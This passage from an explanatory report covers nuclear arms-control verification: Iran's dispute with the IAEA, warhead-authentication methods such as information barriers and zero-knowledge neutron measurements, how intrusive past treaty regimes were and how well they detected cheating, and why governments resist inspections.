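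More specifically, Iran claims that inspections could help its enemies choose targets. Its mission in Vienna made this argument on 18 November, according to *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial in The Jewish Press that rejects the argument. *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, from the newsletter Savage Minds, reports that Iran has also accused Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel.

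Iran also points to the timing of the attacks. Israel struck the day after the board's finding in June 2025. Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* notes that the 2026 war began the day after the IAEA reported renewed activity near the bombed sites. It also quotes Trump on a fortified mountain site near Natanz: "We may hit Pickaxe very soon". The timing gives Iran reason to expect that an unfavourable report could be used to justify an attack. It does not prove that IAEA information guided either attack, since the governments had their own intelligence and Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan had been publicly known for years.

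Even an honest inspector could add to what an attacker knows. Inspectors at the Isfahan tunnels would learn which ones held uranium and whether the entrances were usable, which satellites may not be able to show. The IAEA's board, whose members include the United States, has asked for the agency's reports to give the location of the stock. Reports also leak, as when Tabnak published the November text. Bushehr poses less of a problem, because its location is well known and its fuel comes from Russia.

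The Jewish Press replies that openness is the surest protection against attack. If inspectors confirmed that all the uranium was still in Iran's declared stores, governments would have less reason to fear a secret bomb and a weaker case for attacking. This is plausible, but inspections did not protect Natanz in 2025, when the IAEA was still visiting it. Openness also protects a country less if its enemies object to the stockpile itself, not just the secrecy around it.

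Grossi has responded to Iran's concerns by telling the board that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law and the agency's statute. He has not explicitly condemned the United States and Israel, as Iran demands, but his response is hard to describe as indifferent. He also offered to consider Iran's legitimate safety and security concerns, and suggested to the Security Council in October that the two sides revisit the Cairo agreement. They could, for instance, start with quantities and leave exact storage locations out of written reports. The IAEA would then have a declaration to check later, but it could not verify the uranium until Iran showed inspectors where it was. Iran replied in its letter of 3 November that continuing American threats had removed the conditions for normal inspections.

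## Measuring a warhead without revealing its design

Iran argues that inspections could help its enemies choose targets. States with nuclear weapons worry instead that inspectors who examine a warhead closely enough to confirm that it is real might also learn how to build one.

New START inspectors could accept covered warheads without measuring them, because a decoy would only have counted against the host's own limit. But if a treaty required states to dismantle warheads, a state could cheat by dismantling a decoy in front of inspectors and keeping the real warhead in a secret store. Inspectors would need evidence that each object was a warhead before the host dismantled it.

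The host cannot open the casing for inspectors because the design could help other countries build smaller or more powerful bombs, and an enemy could use it to model the weapon. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) reports that many experts also think Articles I and II of the NPT prohibit disclosing the design. Those articles bar nuclear-weapon states from helping other states make nuclear weapons, and bar those other states from seeking that help.

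Scientists have worked on this problem since the 1990s, but no state has used any of their methods to confirm a warhead under a treaty in force. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues point out in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (2026) that no state has even attempted to verify the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another state.

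### Attributes and templates

Under the attribute method, the two sides agree on a few properties that a warhead should have and that the host is willing to confirm. An instrument might check whether a sealed container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium exceeds a certain mass, and whether it is weapon-grade. Setting up the instrument doesn't require a real warhead, because unclassified samples of plutonium are enough.

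Once the thresholds are fixed, the host knows exactly which frauds will pass, which is the weakness Glaser, Barak and Goldston describe in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Suppose a warhead contains 4 kilograms of plutonium and the threshold is 2 kilograms. The host could remove half the plutonium, or present a plain 2-kilogram lump in a can, and still pass. A higher threshold would make this harder, but it would also reveal more about how much plutonium the warhead contains.

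Under the template method, inspectors compare each object with a reference warhead of the same type. An instrument records a detailed radiation "fingerprint" of each and checks whether the two match. Removing half the plutonium would change the fingerprint, and the method can also distinguish one type of warhead from another.

However, a match proves only that two objects are alike. If the reference is a fake, every copy of it will pass. Inspectors could reduce this risk by taking the reference from a randomly chosen deployed missile, since a country is unlikely to put decoys on missiles it relies on. They would then have to maintain continuity of knowledge over the reference, or over its recorded fingerprint, for as long as they used it. The host would not let them take the fingerprint home, because it is highly secret.

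### Inside an information barrier

Both methods usually depend on an information barrier, which measures secret properties but shows inspectors only an agreed answer. Britain and Norway began building a simple one together in 2007. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes it as a germanium detector connected to a battery-powered electronic unit.

The germanium detector sits outside the sealed container and records gamma rays. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays of particular energies, and the detector can distinguish energies that are close together. Inspectors never see the complete spectrum because it would reveal the plutonium's composition.

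The electronic unit analyses the spectrum. In the later version that Norway and the United Kingdom describe in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), it estimates the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more plutonium-240 builds up, so a high ratio indicates weapon-grade material. Plutonium with 94 per cent plutonium-239 and 6 per cent plutonium-240 has a ratio of nearly 16, while an 80 to 20 mixture has a ratio of 4. If the two sides had agreed on a threshold of 10, the first would pass and the second would fail.

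The unit then shows a green light for a pass or a red light for a failure, and deletes the data. Deletion protects the host but makes it hard to find out what caused a red light, which could be a fake in the container or a faulty or badly placed detector.

Inspectors need another instrument to confirm a minimum mass of plutonium. Some plutonium-240 atoms split on their own, each releasing several neutrons almost at once, so a processor can estimate the mass of plutonium-240 by counting neutrons that arrive together. If it finds 240 grams, and the gamma rays indicate that plutonium-240 makes up 6 per cent of the total, the container holds 4 kilograms of plutonium. If the threshold were 2 kilograms, inspectors would see another green light but not the mass.

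### Two sides that must trust one instrument

A coloured light convinces inspectors only if they trust the instrument that produces it. They need to confirm that the instrument works as designed and that the result comes from a genuine measurement, a process called authentication. The host needs to confirm that the instrument cannot leak secrets, which is called certification.

These needs conflict. If the host supplies the instrument, it could add a hidden switch that turns the light green on command. If the inspectors supply it, they could add a hidden memory that saves the spectrum. Each side would want to take the instrument apart after the measurement, but the host can hardly allow this if any part might still hold secret data. Checks on secret AI training runs would raise the same conflict.

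The two sides can design the instrument together and choose at random which copies to use. Suppose the inspectors supply ten copies, and the host picks eight to take apart and uses the other two. With n copies, the chance that two altered ones both escape examination is

2 ÷ [n × (n − 1)]

or 1 in 45 for ten copies. Kowitt and colleagues give this formula as the limit on undetected tampering, but it holds only if the cheat needs both of the remaining copies. A single altered copy would escape one time in five, and one may be enough to leak a secret.

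Taking copies apart also works poorly for modern electronics. A chip may contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to check one by one. Some researchers have therefore proposed using computers from the 1980s, whose parts are larger and simpler, although their software would still need checking.

### The Trilateral Initiative

The first international attempt to solve these problems began in 1996, when Russia and the United States had plutonium left over from weapons they no longer wanted. Thomas Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* describes how the two governments worked with the IAEA on a system to monitor this material permanently, starting while it was still in a classified form. Ordinary safeguards were unsuitable because inspectors would learn classified information by weighing a weapon component and measuring its composition.

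The experts settled on three attributes: the presence of plutonium, a minimum mass, and limits on its isotopic composition. They agreed on technical requirements for an instrument that would combine neutron and gamma-ray measurements behind an information barrier, and lawyers drafted a model agreement with the IAEA. Scientists continued the work after the initiative ended and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

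The initiative ended in 2002 for political reasons, before either country had submitted any material under the system. Shea, who had run the IAEA's office for it, says that new administrations in both countries "decided to end the effort, call it a success, and walk away". Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, argue that the model agreement could still serve as a basis for new ones. But its three attributes could confirm only that a container held weapon-grade plutonium, not that the plutonium had come from a warhead.

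### Britain and Norway act out a dismantlement

Britain and Norway also tested how inspectors would work inside a weapons plant. In June 2009 they staged an exercise in Norway in which the fictional country of Torland dismantled one of its ten "Odin" nuclear bombs while inspectors from Luvania, also fictional, followed the process. Norway played Torland and Britain played Luvania, which reduced the risk that the Norwegians would learn real secrets. The mock bomb contained cobalt-60, a radioactive metal with no use in a nuclear explosive.

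The inspectors handed over their phones and watches before entering the secure area. The host issued their notepads and reviewed every note. Over several days, the inspectors followed the bomb's core through a series of sealed containers. They scanned people, equipment and other containers for gamma rays and neutrons on the way in and out, so that nobody could remove the core or bring in a false source. This took a lot of time. Two prototype information barriers, one built in each country, identified the cobalt.

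But Torland supplied all the equipment in the secure area, and its staff took the measurements. Nobody authenticated that equipment during the exercise, so the exercise tested the procedures well but did little to show whether inspectors could catch a dishonest host.

A second exercise, in December 2010, went worse. The countries switched roles, and Norwegian inspectors visited a site at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The hosts had orders to put security first and withheld the building plans. The inspectors could not work out how someone might remove material from the building. The hosts also refused to discuss how the containers were made, so the inspectors could not judge whether their seals and radiation detector would work. They left without a suitable plan for future inspections.

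The team tested the information barrier in 2012 on samples containing hundreds of grams of plutonium at Dounreay, in Scotland, and in 2014 tested a more accurate version on standard samples. Norway and the United Kingdom reported in 2015 that the barrier could confirm the presence of weapon-grade plutonium under laboratory conditions. They had not yet worked out how to interpret a result in a weapons plant, where the inspectors would not know what was in the container.

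### Proof without the secret

An information barrier has to protect a secret after measuring it. Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston of Princeton and Boaz Barak, then at Microsoft, proposed a way to avoid recording the secret. Their method, best known from a 2014 paper in Nature, adapts the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else.

They illustrate the idea with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob checks nine pairs of his choice and finds that they match, so he can be fairly confident that the tenth does too. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If the totals are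 equal, the bags held the same number, but Bob cannot tell what it was because he does not know how many marbles were already in the buckets.

In the warhead measurement, bubbles take the place of the marbles. A generator fires neutrons through the warhead at an array of tubes filled with gel. The gel contains tiny droplets of overheated liquid, which can boil into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. Thick or dense parts of the warhead block more neutrons, so fewer bubbles form in the tubes behind them. Together, the bubble counts from all the tubes would form an image of the warhead.

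To hide the image, the host secretly preloads each tube with bubbles before the inspection. The two sides agree on a total, N-max, which is the number of bubbles a tube would collect with nothing in front of it. The host then sets

preload = N-max − bubbles expected from a genuine warhead

The following example uses invented counts and an N-max of 1,000.

| Position of tube | Secret preload | Added by genuine warhead | Total | Added by fake | Total |
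|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind thick metal | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 420 | 1,120 |
| Behind thin metal | 250 | 750 | 1,000 | 760 | 1,010 |
| Beside the object | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

These are averages, and individual counts vary by about the square root of 1,000, or 32. With a genuine warhead, inspectors see about 1,000 bubbles in every tube, a number they knew in advance. With the fake, the count in the first tube is almost four standard deviations too high.

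The random variation must not reveal anything either. If the host put exactly 700 bubbles in the first tube every time, only the 300 from the warhead would vary, and repeated totals would differ by about 17. An inspector could infer the secret count from that variation. The preload therefore has to vary randomly too, which it does if the host creates it by exposing the tube to neutrons.

A dishonest host could try to preload the tubes to match a fake. To prevent this, the host has to offer two sets of tubes, and the inspectors choose which to use on the reference warhead and which on the object they are testing. If the host prepared one set for each object, inspectors with a sufficiently sensitive measurement would have a 50 per cent chance of catching it in each round. Its chance of getting through five rounds would be 1 in 32.

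In *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston simulated the method on a test object with no nuclear material, using 367 detectors and an N-max of 1,000. When they replaced the object's tungsten rings with lead, more neutrons got through. Readings from 60 to 65 detectors were enough to catch this fake more than 99 per cent of the time, if inspectors accepted that 5 per cent of genuine objects would fail and need another test.

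The Nature simulations raised N-max to 5,000, reducing the random variation from about 3.2 to 1.4 per cent of the count. A fake with the right shape but the wrong isotope would be harder to detect, because the fast neutrons in these simulations cause fission in uranium-235 and uranium-238 at similar rates. Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, therefore added slower neutrons. They simulated a plutonium sphere that would produce about 1,540 bubbles per detector, and hid that number by bringing each detector's total to 10,000.

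### The experiment with metal cubes

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the idea with real neutrons in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). They arranged aluminium and steel cubes in a pattern to represent a warhead, covered them with a hood, and placed seven bubble detectors behind them. After ten exposures, N-max was 1,191.

The correct pattern produced a nearly flat reading, varying no more than chance would explain. The team then tried four fakes. Reversing the pattern, adding a steel cube and removing one all produced deviations that would almost never occur by chance. Replacing one steel cube with an aluminium one was harder to detect, because a genuine object would produce a deviation at least that large 1.3 per cent of the time. If the two sides had agreed on a 1 per cent false alarm rate, this fake would have passed.

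The team also calculated how well a host could cheat with many objects. Suppose it presents nine fakes alongside one genuine reference, and preloads nine sets of detectors for the fakes and one for the reference. There is a one in ten chance that the inspectors happen to match every set correctly. If they do not, and the measurement misses a mismatch 10 per cent of the time, the host's total chance of success is

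0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19 per cent

A second independent round would reduce this to less than 4 per cent. However, the experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it showed that the principle works but not that the method would work on a warhead.

### What could go wrong

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the proposal in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* and saw no way to avoid needing a trusted reference. Without one, all the objects could match each other and still be empty containers. The proposal also requires the reference warhead itself to be present at every inspection, which is harder to arrange than storing a recorded fingerprint.

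Their other main concern was that the method protects secrets only if nothing goes wrong with the measurement. If the warhead is slightly misaligned, its edges will appear in the readings. If the neutron generator fails to start, the tubes will contain only the preload, which is the warhead's image in reverse. Even tiny errors could reveal something if they recur over many inspections. Showing inspectors that the system can reject a fake is also risky, because any failed test may expose part of the preload.

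Mixing up the tubes before anyone counts the bubbles would help, since inspectors could still see that some totals were wrong but not where. Glaser and Goldston suggest another safeguard, in which someone photographs the tubes without developing the film and the host then checks the tubes in private. If the readings reveal nothing secret, the host releases them, and inspectors compare them with the photographs to check that nobody has changed them. This protects an honest host from an accident, but a cheating host could use it to withhold a bad result and claim that the equipment had failed. Both sides would need to agree in advance on how many results the host could withhold.

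The Sandia team still thought it valuable to let inspectors choose the detectors at the last minute, even with other kinds of instrument. Cryptographers can repeat a test thousands of times in software, but each neutron measurement could take tens of minutes to hours.

### Simpler circuits and secret lists

Kowitt and colleagues recently tried to make the equipment easier to trust by building an information barrier from about 500 ordinary electronic parts, such as resistors and transistors, with no software or digital chips. Each part is large enough to X-ray or test individually. The raw signal from the detector passes through only 15 of the parts.

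Their instrument identifies uranium by which neutrons the uranium absorbs. A generator sends out a pulse of neutrons with many energies, and those with higher energy reach the detector sooner. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons that would otherwise arrive about 56 microseconds after the pulse. The circuit counts neutrons between 54 and 58 microseconds, and again between 95 and 105 microseconds, when neither uranium-235 nor uranium-238 has a strong effect. The ratio of the first count rate to the second falls as the amount of uranium-235 rises.

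The ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235. The difference was six times the measurement error. To hide how much uranium-235 a real warhead contained, the host would put a uranium foil of secret thickness in the beam. It would use the same foil for the reference and the object under test, so inspectors could compare the two ratios without knowing how much of the absorption came from the warhead.

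The parts are much easier to check than a modern chip, but the team tested only thin uranium plates. It had no plutonium and has not yet tried a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. The generator's output varied by more than 15 per cent on one day, and the main result leaves out the unstable measurements. The team has not worked out a full certification procedure, which would also have to cover the detector, power supply and cables. Interest in the problem extends beyond the West, as Kowitt and colleagues cite a recent study from the China Institute of Atomic Energy that combines zero-knowledge verification with deep learning.

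*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a way to track warheads without revealing where they are. Each state would commit to its records in encoded form, so that it could not change them later, and then prove that they satisfy the treaty without disclosing them. The prototype supports a Russian standard for encoding data, since neither side is likely to trust a system that relies only on the other's cryptography. The proof covers only the records, so inspectors would still need a measurement to confirm that a listed object was a warhead.

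The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification is a group of more than 25 states with and without nuclear weapons. Its *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* concludes that several countries should be able to combine such tools to monitor a dismantlement together without exposing secrets, though difficult problems remain. But inspectors would check only the warheads a state chose to present. To find any it had kept back, they would need the same leads and access rights as they would to find a secret enrichment plant, and a stored warhead would be much easier to hide.

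## Which regimes were most intrusive, and what that bought

Governments have accepted very intrusive inspections even without an agreed way to confirm that an object is a warhead. Russia and the United States let each other's officials count covered warheads at missile bases, and Iran let IAEA inspectors into its enrichment plants every day. The table compares eight regimes on the five dimensions of intrusiveness.

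| Regime | Depth | Notice | Right of refusal | Continuity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | Satellite images and other remote sensing | None | None; neither side could interfere | Repeated satellite passes | Whole territory, from outside |
| INF | Measuring missiles, using radiation detectors; X-rays at one factory gate | 16 hours before arrival; site named after landing | None at listed sites | Permanent at one factory per side, plus visits | Listed missile sites |
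| START I | Measuring missiles, checking warhead numbers | 16 hours before arrival | A side could suspend inspections in a crisis | Permanent at a few factories, plus visits | Listed bases and plants |
| New START | Counting the warheads on a chosen missile | 32 hours before arrival; site named after landing | None at listed bases | Up to 18 visits a year | Listed bases |
| Early safeguards | Measuring material, checking records | Visits announced ahead | No access beyond the listed items | Periodic visits | Particular reactors, plants or shipments |
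| Comprehensive safeguards | Measuring and sampling at agreed points | 24 hours to a week; some visits unannounced | State can reject individual inspectors | Periodic visits, seals and cameras | All declared nuclear material |
| Additional Protocol | Looking around, swipe samples | 24 hours, or 2 on a site under inspection | State can manage access or offer alternatives | Occasional visits | Almost any location |
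| JCPOA | As above, plus enrichment readings and counts of centrifuge parts | Same day at enrichment plants; up to 24 days at disputed sites | Iran had one vote in eight | Constant electronic monitoring of key plants | Ore, centrifuges and imports, plus almost any location |

None of the eight regimes ranks first in every column. START I was very intrusive, but according to Baker, its crisis clause let either side suspend nearly all of the treaty's verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces, because neither would risk exposing them when it most feared an attack.

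### Was the JCPOA the most intrusive?

Supporters of the JCPOA often called it the most intrusive inspection regime ever agreed, which is reasonable if they exclude countries that had little choice about accepting inspections. Iraq had to accept more after its defeat in 1991, when even the president's palaces were open to inspection. After the First World War, foreign supervisors checked Germany's army and aircraft industry.

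The JCPOA was in some respects less intrusive than the bilateral treaties. Iran admitted an international agency's staff but kept Americans out, while the Soviet Union let its main adversary's officials live beside a missile factory for years. New START inspectors stood next to deployed nuclear weapons, whereas inspectors under the JCPOA had no routine access to Iranian military bases and had to justify each request to visit one. Baker also finds only one new type of monitoring in the JCPOA, the procurement channel. The rest was mostly standard methods used more often or in more kinds of places.

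The claim is therefore sound if it means that no undefeated state has accepted wider or more continuous monitoring of its civilian nuclear industry, but it is wrong about access to weapons and military sites.

### Putting a number on verification

Most arms control agreements have no comparable arrangements. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, analysed 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and reported that 40 per cent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight.

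In September 2026 the centre published a scoring of 31 agreements on a scale from 0 to 100. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, used six variables:

- the number of verification mechanisms (weight 2.0);
- the depth of inspectors' access (2.0);
- whether inspections start automatically or the host can delay or reject them (1.5);
- the number of phases in a weapon's life that verification covers (1.5);
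- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties;
- provisions on national technical means.

They gave the last two less weight but did not state how much.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| JCPOA | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

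On average, treaties on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher than treaties on low-risk ones. Wan and colleagues describe the link between danger and verification as "fuzzy", because several treaties do not fit it. They think "political symmetry" explains the highest scores better, since the two superpowers had equal reason and ability to demand inspections of each other. The JCPOA fits this explanation poorly, because it came fourth even though it opened only Iran's nuclear programme to inspectors.

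The exact scores deserve little weight because they come from a two-day online workshop in April 2026, where about 60 professionals, early-career researchers and students worked with the Alva Myrdal Centre's data. An article introducing the database is still under review, according to the centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*.

The weights are also a matter of judgement, and the team built a tool that lets users change them and see how the ranking changes. Suppose one treaty scores 80 for its number of mechanisms and 40 for depth, while another scores 50 and 75. With equal weights, the second treaty ranks higher, by 62.5 to 60. If the number of mechanisms counts double, the first ranks higher, by about 67 to 58. Counting mechanisms can also mislead. New START combined inspections that START I had kept separate, which lowers its count without reducing what inspectors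 learned. New START and START I are less than two points apart, so their order could easily change.

Near the bottom of the list, the Biological Weapons Convention scores 18.82, nearly a third as much as START I, despite having no inspections. The Antarctic Treaty scores even lower, although it gives observers from its main parties access to every station on the continent at any time. In terms of notice and right of refusal, that is more intrusive than anything the superpowers accepted for their missiles. Governments could grant this access easily because they keep few military secrets in Antarctica.

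The broad ranking is still useful. It places three bilateral treaties above the JCPOA, which matches the comparison of what inspectors could do at military sites.

### Who does the inspecting

The same workshop produced *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a study of inspectors by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, which the centre published in June 2026. It examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time and used an institution's inspectors 4.9 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time.

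One reason is the number of inspection relationships. Two states need only one, but 100 states that all inspected each other would need 4,950. An international staff reduces that to 100, one for each state. A government under suspicion also finds it harder to dismiss the staff's findings as a rival's propaganda. Even so, more than half of the multilateral cases in the data had no institutional inspectors.

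Institutions also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other, partly because the IAEA has more than a thousand facilities to cover and can't keep people at each one. By contrast, all ten clauses against interfering with national technical means and all seven bans on concealment were in bilateral treaties. Few countries had spy satellites in those decades, so most members of a multilateral treaty would have gained little from such a clause.

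### The detection record

Baker judged in 2023 that the strongest widely used verification system for each type of agreement had no known major failure. For non-proliferation, this is comprehensive safeguards combined with the Additional Protocol. For US-Russian arms limits, it is the verification system used in the INF Treaty, START I and New START. For test bans, it is the International Monitoring System.

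Safeguards at declared plants have the longest record. Baker found no case in about 50 years of a state diverting a significant quantity from a plant under comprehensive safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to divert safeguarded material but never did. Seven countries have sought nuclear weapons while non-nuclear members of the NPT, and none acquired one before leaving the treaty. Comprehensive safeguards without the Protocol did much worse at detecting secret plants, missing them in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

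This record is encouraging but limited, because the strongest systems have faced few challenges. Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying the Additional Protocol, and that depends on Baker's reading of its intentions, which Iran disputes. The International Monitoring System detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, but North Korea announced them and was not trying to hide them. Even a network with a 61 per cent chance of detecting each test would detect all six about one time in 20.

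Choosing the strongest systems in hindsight also makes them look more reliable than they are. In 1990, comprehensive safeguards were the strongest non-proliferation system and had no known major failure. The failure in Iraq became known a year later, governments added the Protocol, and the older system now counts as a weak predecessor.

Successful cheating would not appear in the record, but Baker gives two reasons to think little of it has occurred. First, a government that builds a bomb to deter enemies or gain prestige usually wants others to know. Of the ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce them. Second, new governments tend to reveal what their predecessors hid. These reasons are convincing for a finished arsenal but much less so for a small research programme or a few undeclared missiles in a depot.

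Inspectors achieved some of this only with outside help. The IAEA has investigated undeclared nuclear facilities in four countries, and its ordinary procedures did not provide the first lead in any of them. It learned of the facilities in Iran, North Korea and Syria mainly from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers from the Security Council.

### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

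The most serious accusation of secret cheating under the three intrusive US-Russian treaties concerned the 9M729, a Russian ground-launched cruise missile. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing it to a range banned by the INF Treaty. Russia denied this and later said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, just under the 500-kilometre limit.

Inspectors had no chance to find the missile because their inspection rights under the INF Treaty had ended in 2001, 13 years before the accusation. The United States had to rely on its own intelligence. Even if inspections had continued, they would have covered only listed sites, and the permanent team at Votkinsk would have been watching a different factory.

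Daniel Coats, then US director of national intelligence, explained in 2018 how Russia had disguised the missile. Russia first tested it well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher, but to less than 500 kilometres. Neither test looked like a violation by itself, so analysts had to establish that both involved the same missile.

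According to Baker, the United States raised the matter about five years after the missile's development began, and testing continued for roughly another two years. Five years after the first accusation, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of these missiles, less than a fifteenth of the Soviet intermediate-range force before the treaty. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, because it probably exposed the missile before Russia gained a substantial advantage from it.

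That is fair about detection, but Russia kept the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Russia also accused the United States of violations, arguing for example that armed drones counted as banned cruise missiles. Baker finds that argument weak, but there was no neutral inspectorate to settle either side's claims.

### When detection changes nothing

The INF dispute is one of several cases in which detecting a violation was not enough to reverse it. Inspectors exposed North Korea's false declaration in 1992, but North Korea later built the bomb. The IAEA's board reported Syria to the Security Council in 2011, but the Council did nothing. More inspections might have improved the evidence in these cases, but they would not have led to a penalty.

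The IAEA can impose few penalties on its own. It can cut off technical assistance, ask for the return of material and equipment, and suspend a member's privileges. Baker doubts these penalties would do much to deter a country set on building a weapon.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is reluctant to confront cheating because it wants to protect negotiations, and that it keeps to agreements long after opponents have stopped. Years passed between the first accusation over the 9M729 and the American withdrawal, which gives this argument some support. But withdrawal also freed Russia to build as many of the missiles as it liked, so waiting was not obviously a mistake. A government may also hesitate to publish its evidence because doing so can show the violator how to hide better.

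### Why governments refuse inspectors

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that agreements are rare because inspectors would learn more than whether the other side is complying. This can block an agreement even when both sides would save money by limiting weapons and inspectors could check the limits. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Governments therefore face a trade-off between transparency and security.

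Their model has two governments. One might secretly build a weapon, and the other can monitor it and reward it for restraint. Leaving out the discount on future gains, secret building does not pay if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that the effort produces the weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the two governments' total gain from an agreement, G is what the weapon would be worth to the cheat, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

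Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 20, G (the value of the weapon) is 50 and k is 1. The right side is then 4 and the left side is 2 + 18τ, so monitoring must have at least an 11 per cent chance of detection to provide the minimum transparency for an agreement. If G is 100, that minimum rises to 39 per cent.

Security sets a maximum level of inspection. As inspectors learn more, the monitoring government becomes more able to win a war or an arms race, and at some point it would gain more from exploiting what it knows than from keeping the agreement. If that point comes at 30 per cent and the minimum is 39 per cent, no level of inspection will satisfy both governments. Without this trade-off, an agreement would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, because the two sides could add inspectors. An appendix by Coe and Vaynman shows that the main results also hold when both sides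 can arm.

Their historical cases fit the argument well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. The powers could not agree to limit armies or aircraft, which would have needed inspections. In 1932, the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In Iraq, the office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed visits to that office and to the palaces even after it had suspended the programmes, and Washington took the obstruction as evidence of guilt.

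The trade-off changed during the INF talks. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of missile-related sites. American officials later realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right at the most secret American plants, and decided they could not accept their own proposal. The treaty became possible when negotiators narrowed the inspections to listed sites and one factory gate. The same reasoning explains why the JCPOA covered Iran's enrichment plants much more thoroughly than its military bases, since regular visits to those bases could have given the United States targets for a future war.

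### Other explanations

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), by John Maurer, points out that governments negotiate for different reasons: to disarm, to make war less likely or to gain an advantage. A government that expects to win an arms race may not want a fair limit. Coe and Vaynman answer that even this government should prefer to secure its lead more cheaply by agreement. This holds in their model, where the two sides can always divide the savings. In practice, a weaker power seems very unlikely to sign a treaty that makes its inferiority permanent, unless it has lost a war.

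The trade-off also does not fully explain when agreements happen. Missiles did not become much easier to inspect between the failed INF talks of 1983 and the treaty of 1987. *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman, 2026) proposes that political upheaval in a rival country can make an agreement possible. A government that is sure its adversary will cheat sees no point in an agreement. If a change of leadership makes it unsure, an agreement becomes worth trying, but only with intrusive inspections in case the old view was right. In 1987, American officials disagreed about whether Mikhail Gorbachev intended to cooperate, while Gorbachev's advisers were studying Ronald Reagan's troubles at home. The trade-off still mattered, because the inspections had to be safe enough for both sides.

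A neutral inspectorate could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state complied. But both sides would have to trust it to report cheating and keep everything else secret. US intelligence agencies broke that trust when they used the UN inspections in Iraq for their own purposes.

### Reciprocity and small beginnings

Governments accept intrusion more readily when others accept it too. During the NPT negotiations, countries without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. Baker reports that the nuclear-weapon states eased this concern by volunteering their own civilian plants for safeguards. Uranium producers opposed safeguards on mining.

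Experience with a weak system also made a stronger one easier to accept. Early safeguards covered only research reactors, when governments regarded short-notice inspections as a violation of sovereignty. The negotiators of comprehensive safeguards assumed that intelligence services would find and report secret plants, and that few countries could build a whole fuel cycle alone. After Iraq proved them wrong, the remedies that existing agreements allowed spread quickly. The Additional Protocol required a new agreement with each state, and dozens of states still don't have one. A weak first agreement therefore helps most if it lets inspectors add methods later without new ratification.

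### What inspections cost

The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million for 2022, according to Baker. Coe and Vaynman put the world's military spending at $2.7 trillion in 2016, so a year of safeguards cost about as much as half an hour of that spending. Inspectors spend about 14,000 days in the field each year, so the budget comes to a little over $10,000 for each of those days.

Inspectors' salaries account for only a small part of this budget. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA inspectors earn 80,000 to 130,000 dollars a year, which comes to at most about 35 million dollars a year for the roughly 270 inspectors that the Department of Energy counted. The rest has to cover equipment, laboratories, analysts and other staff. For comparison, the organisation that runs the test-ban sensors spent about 106 million dollars on verification in 2020.

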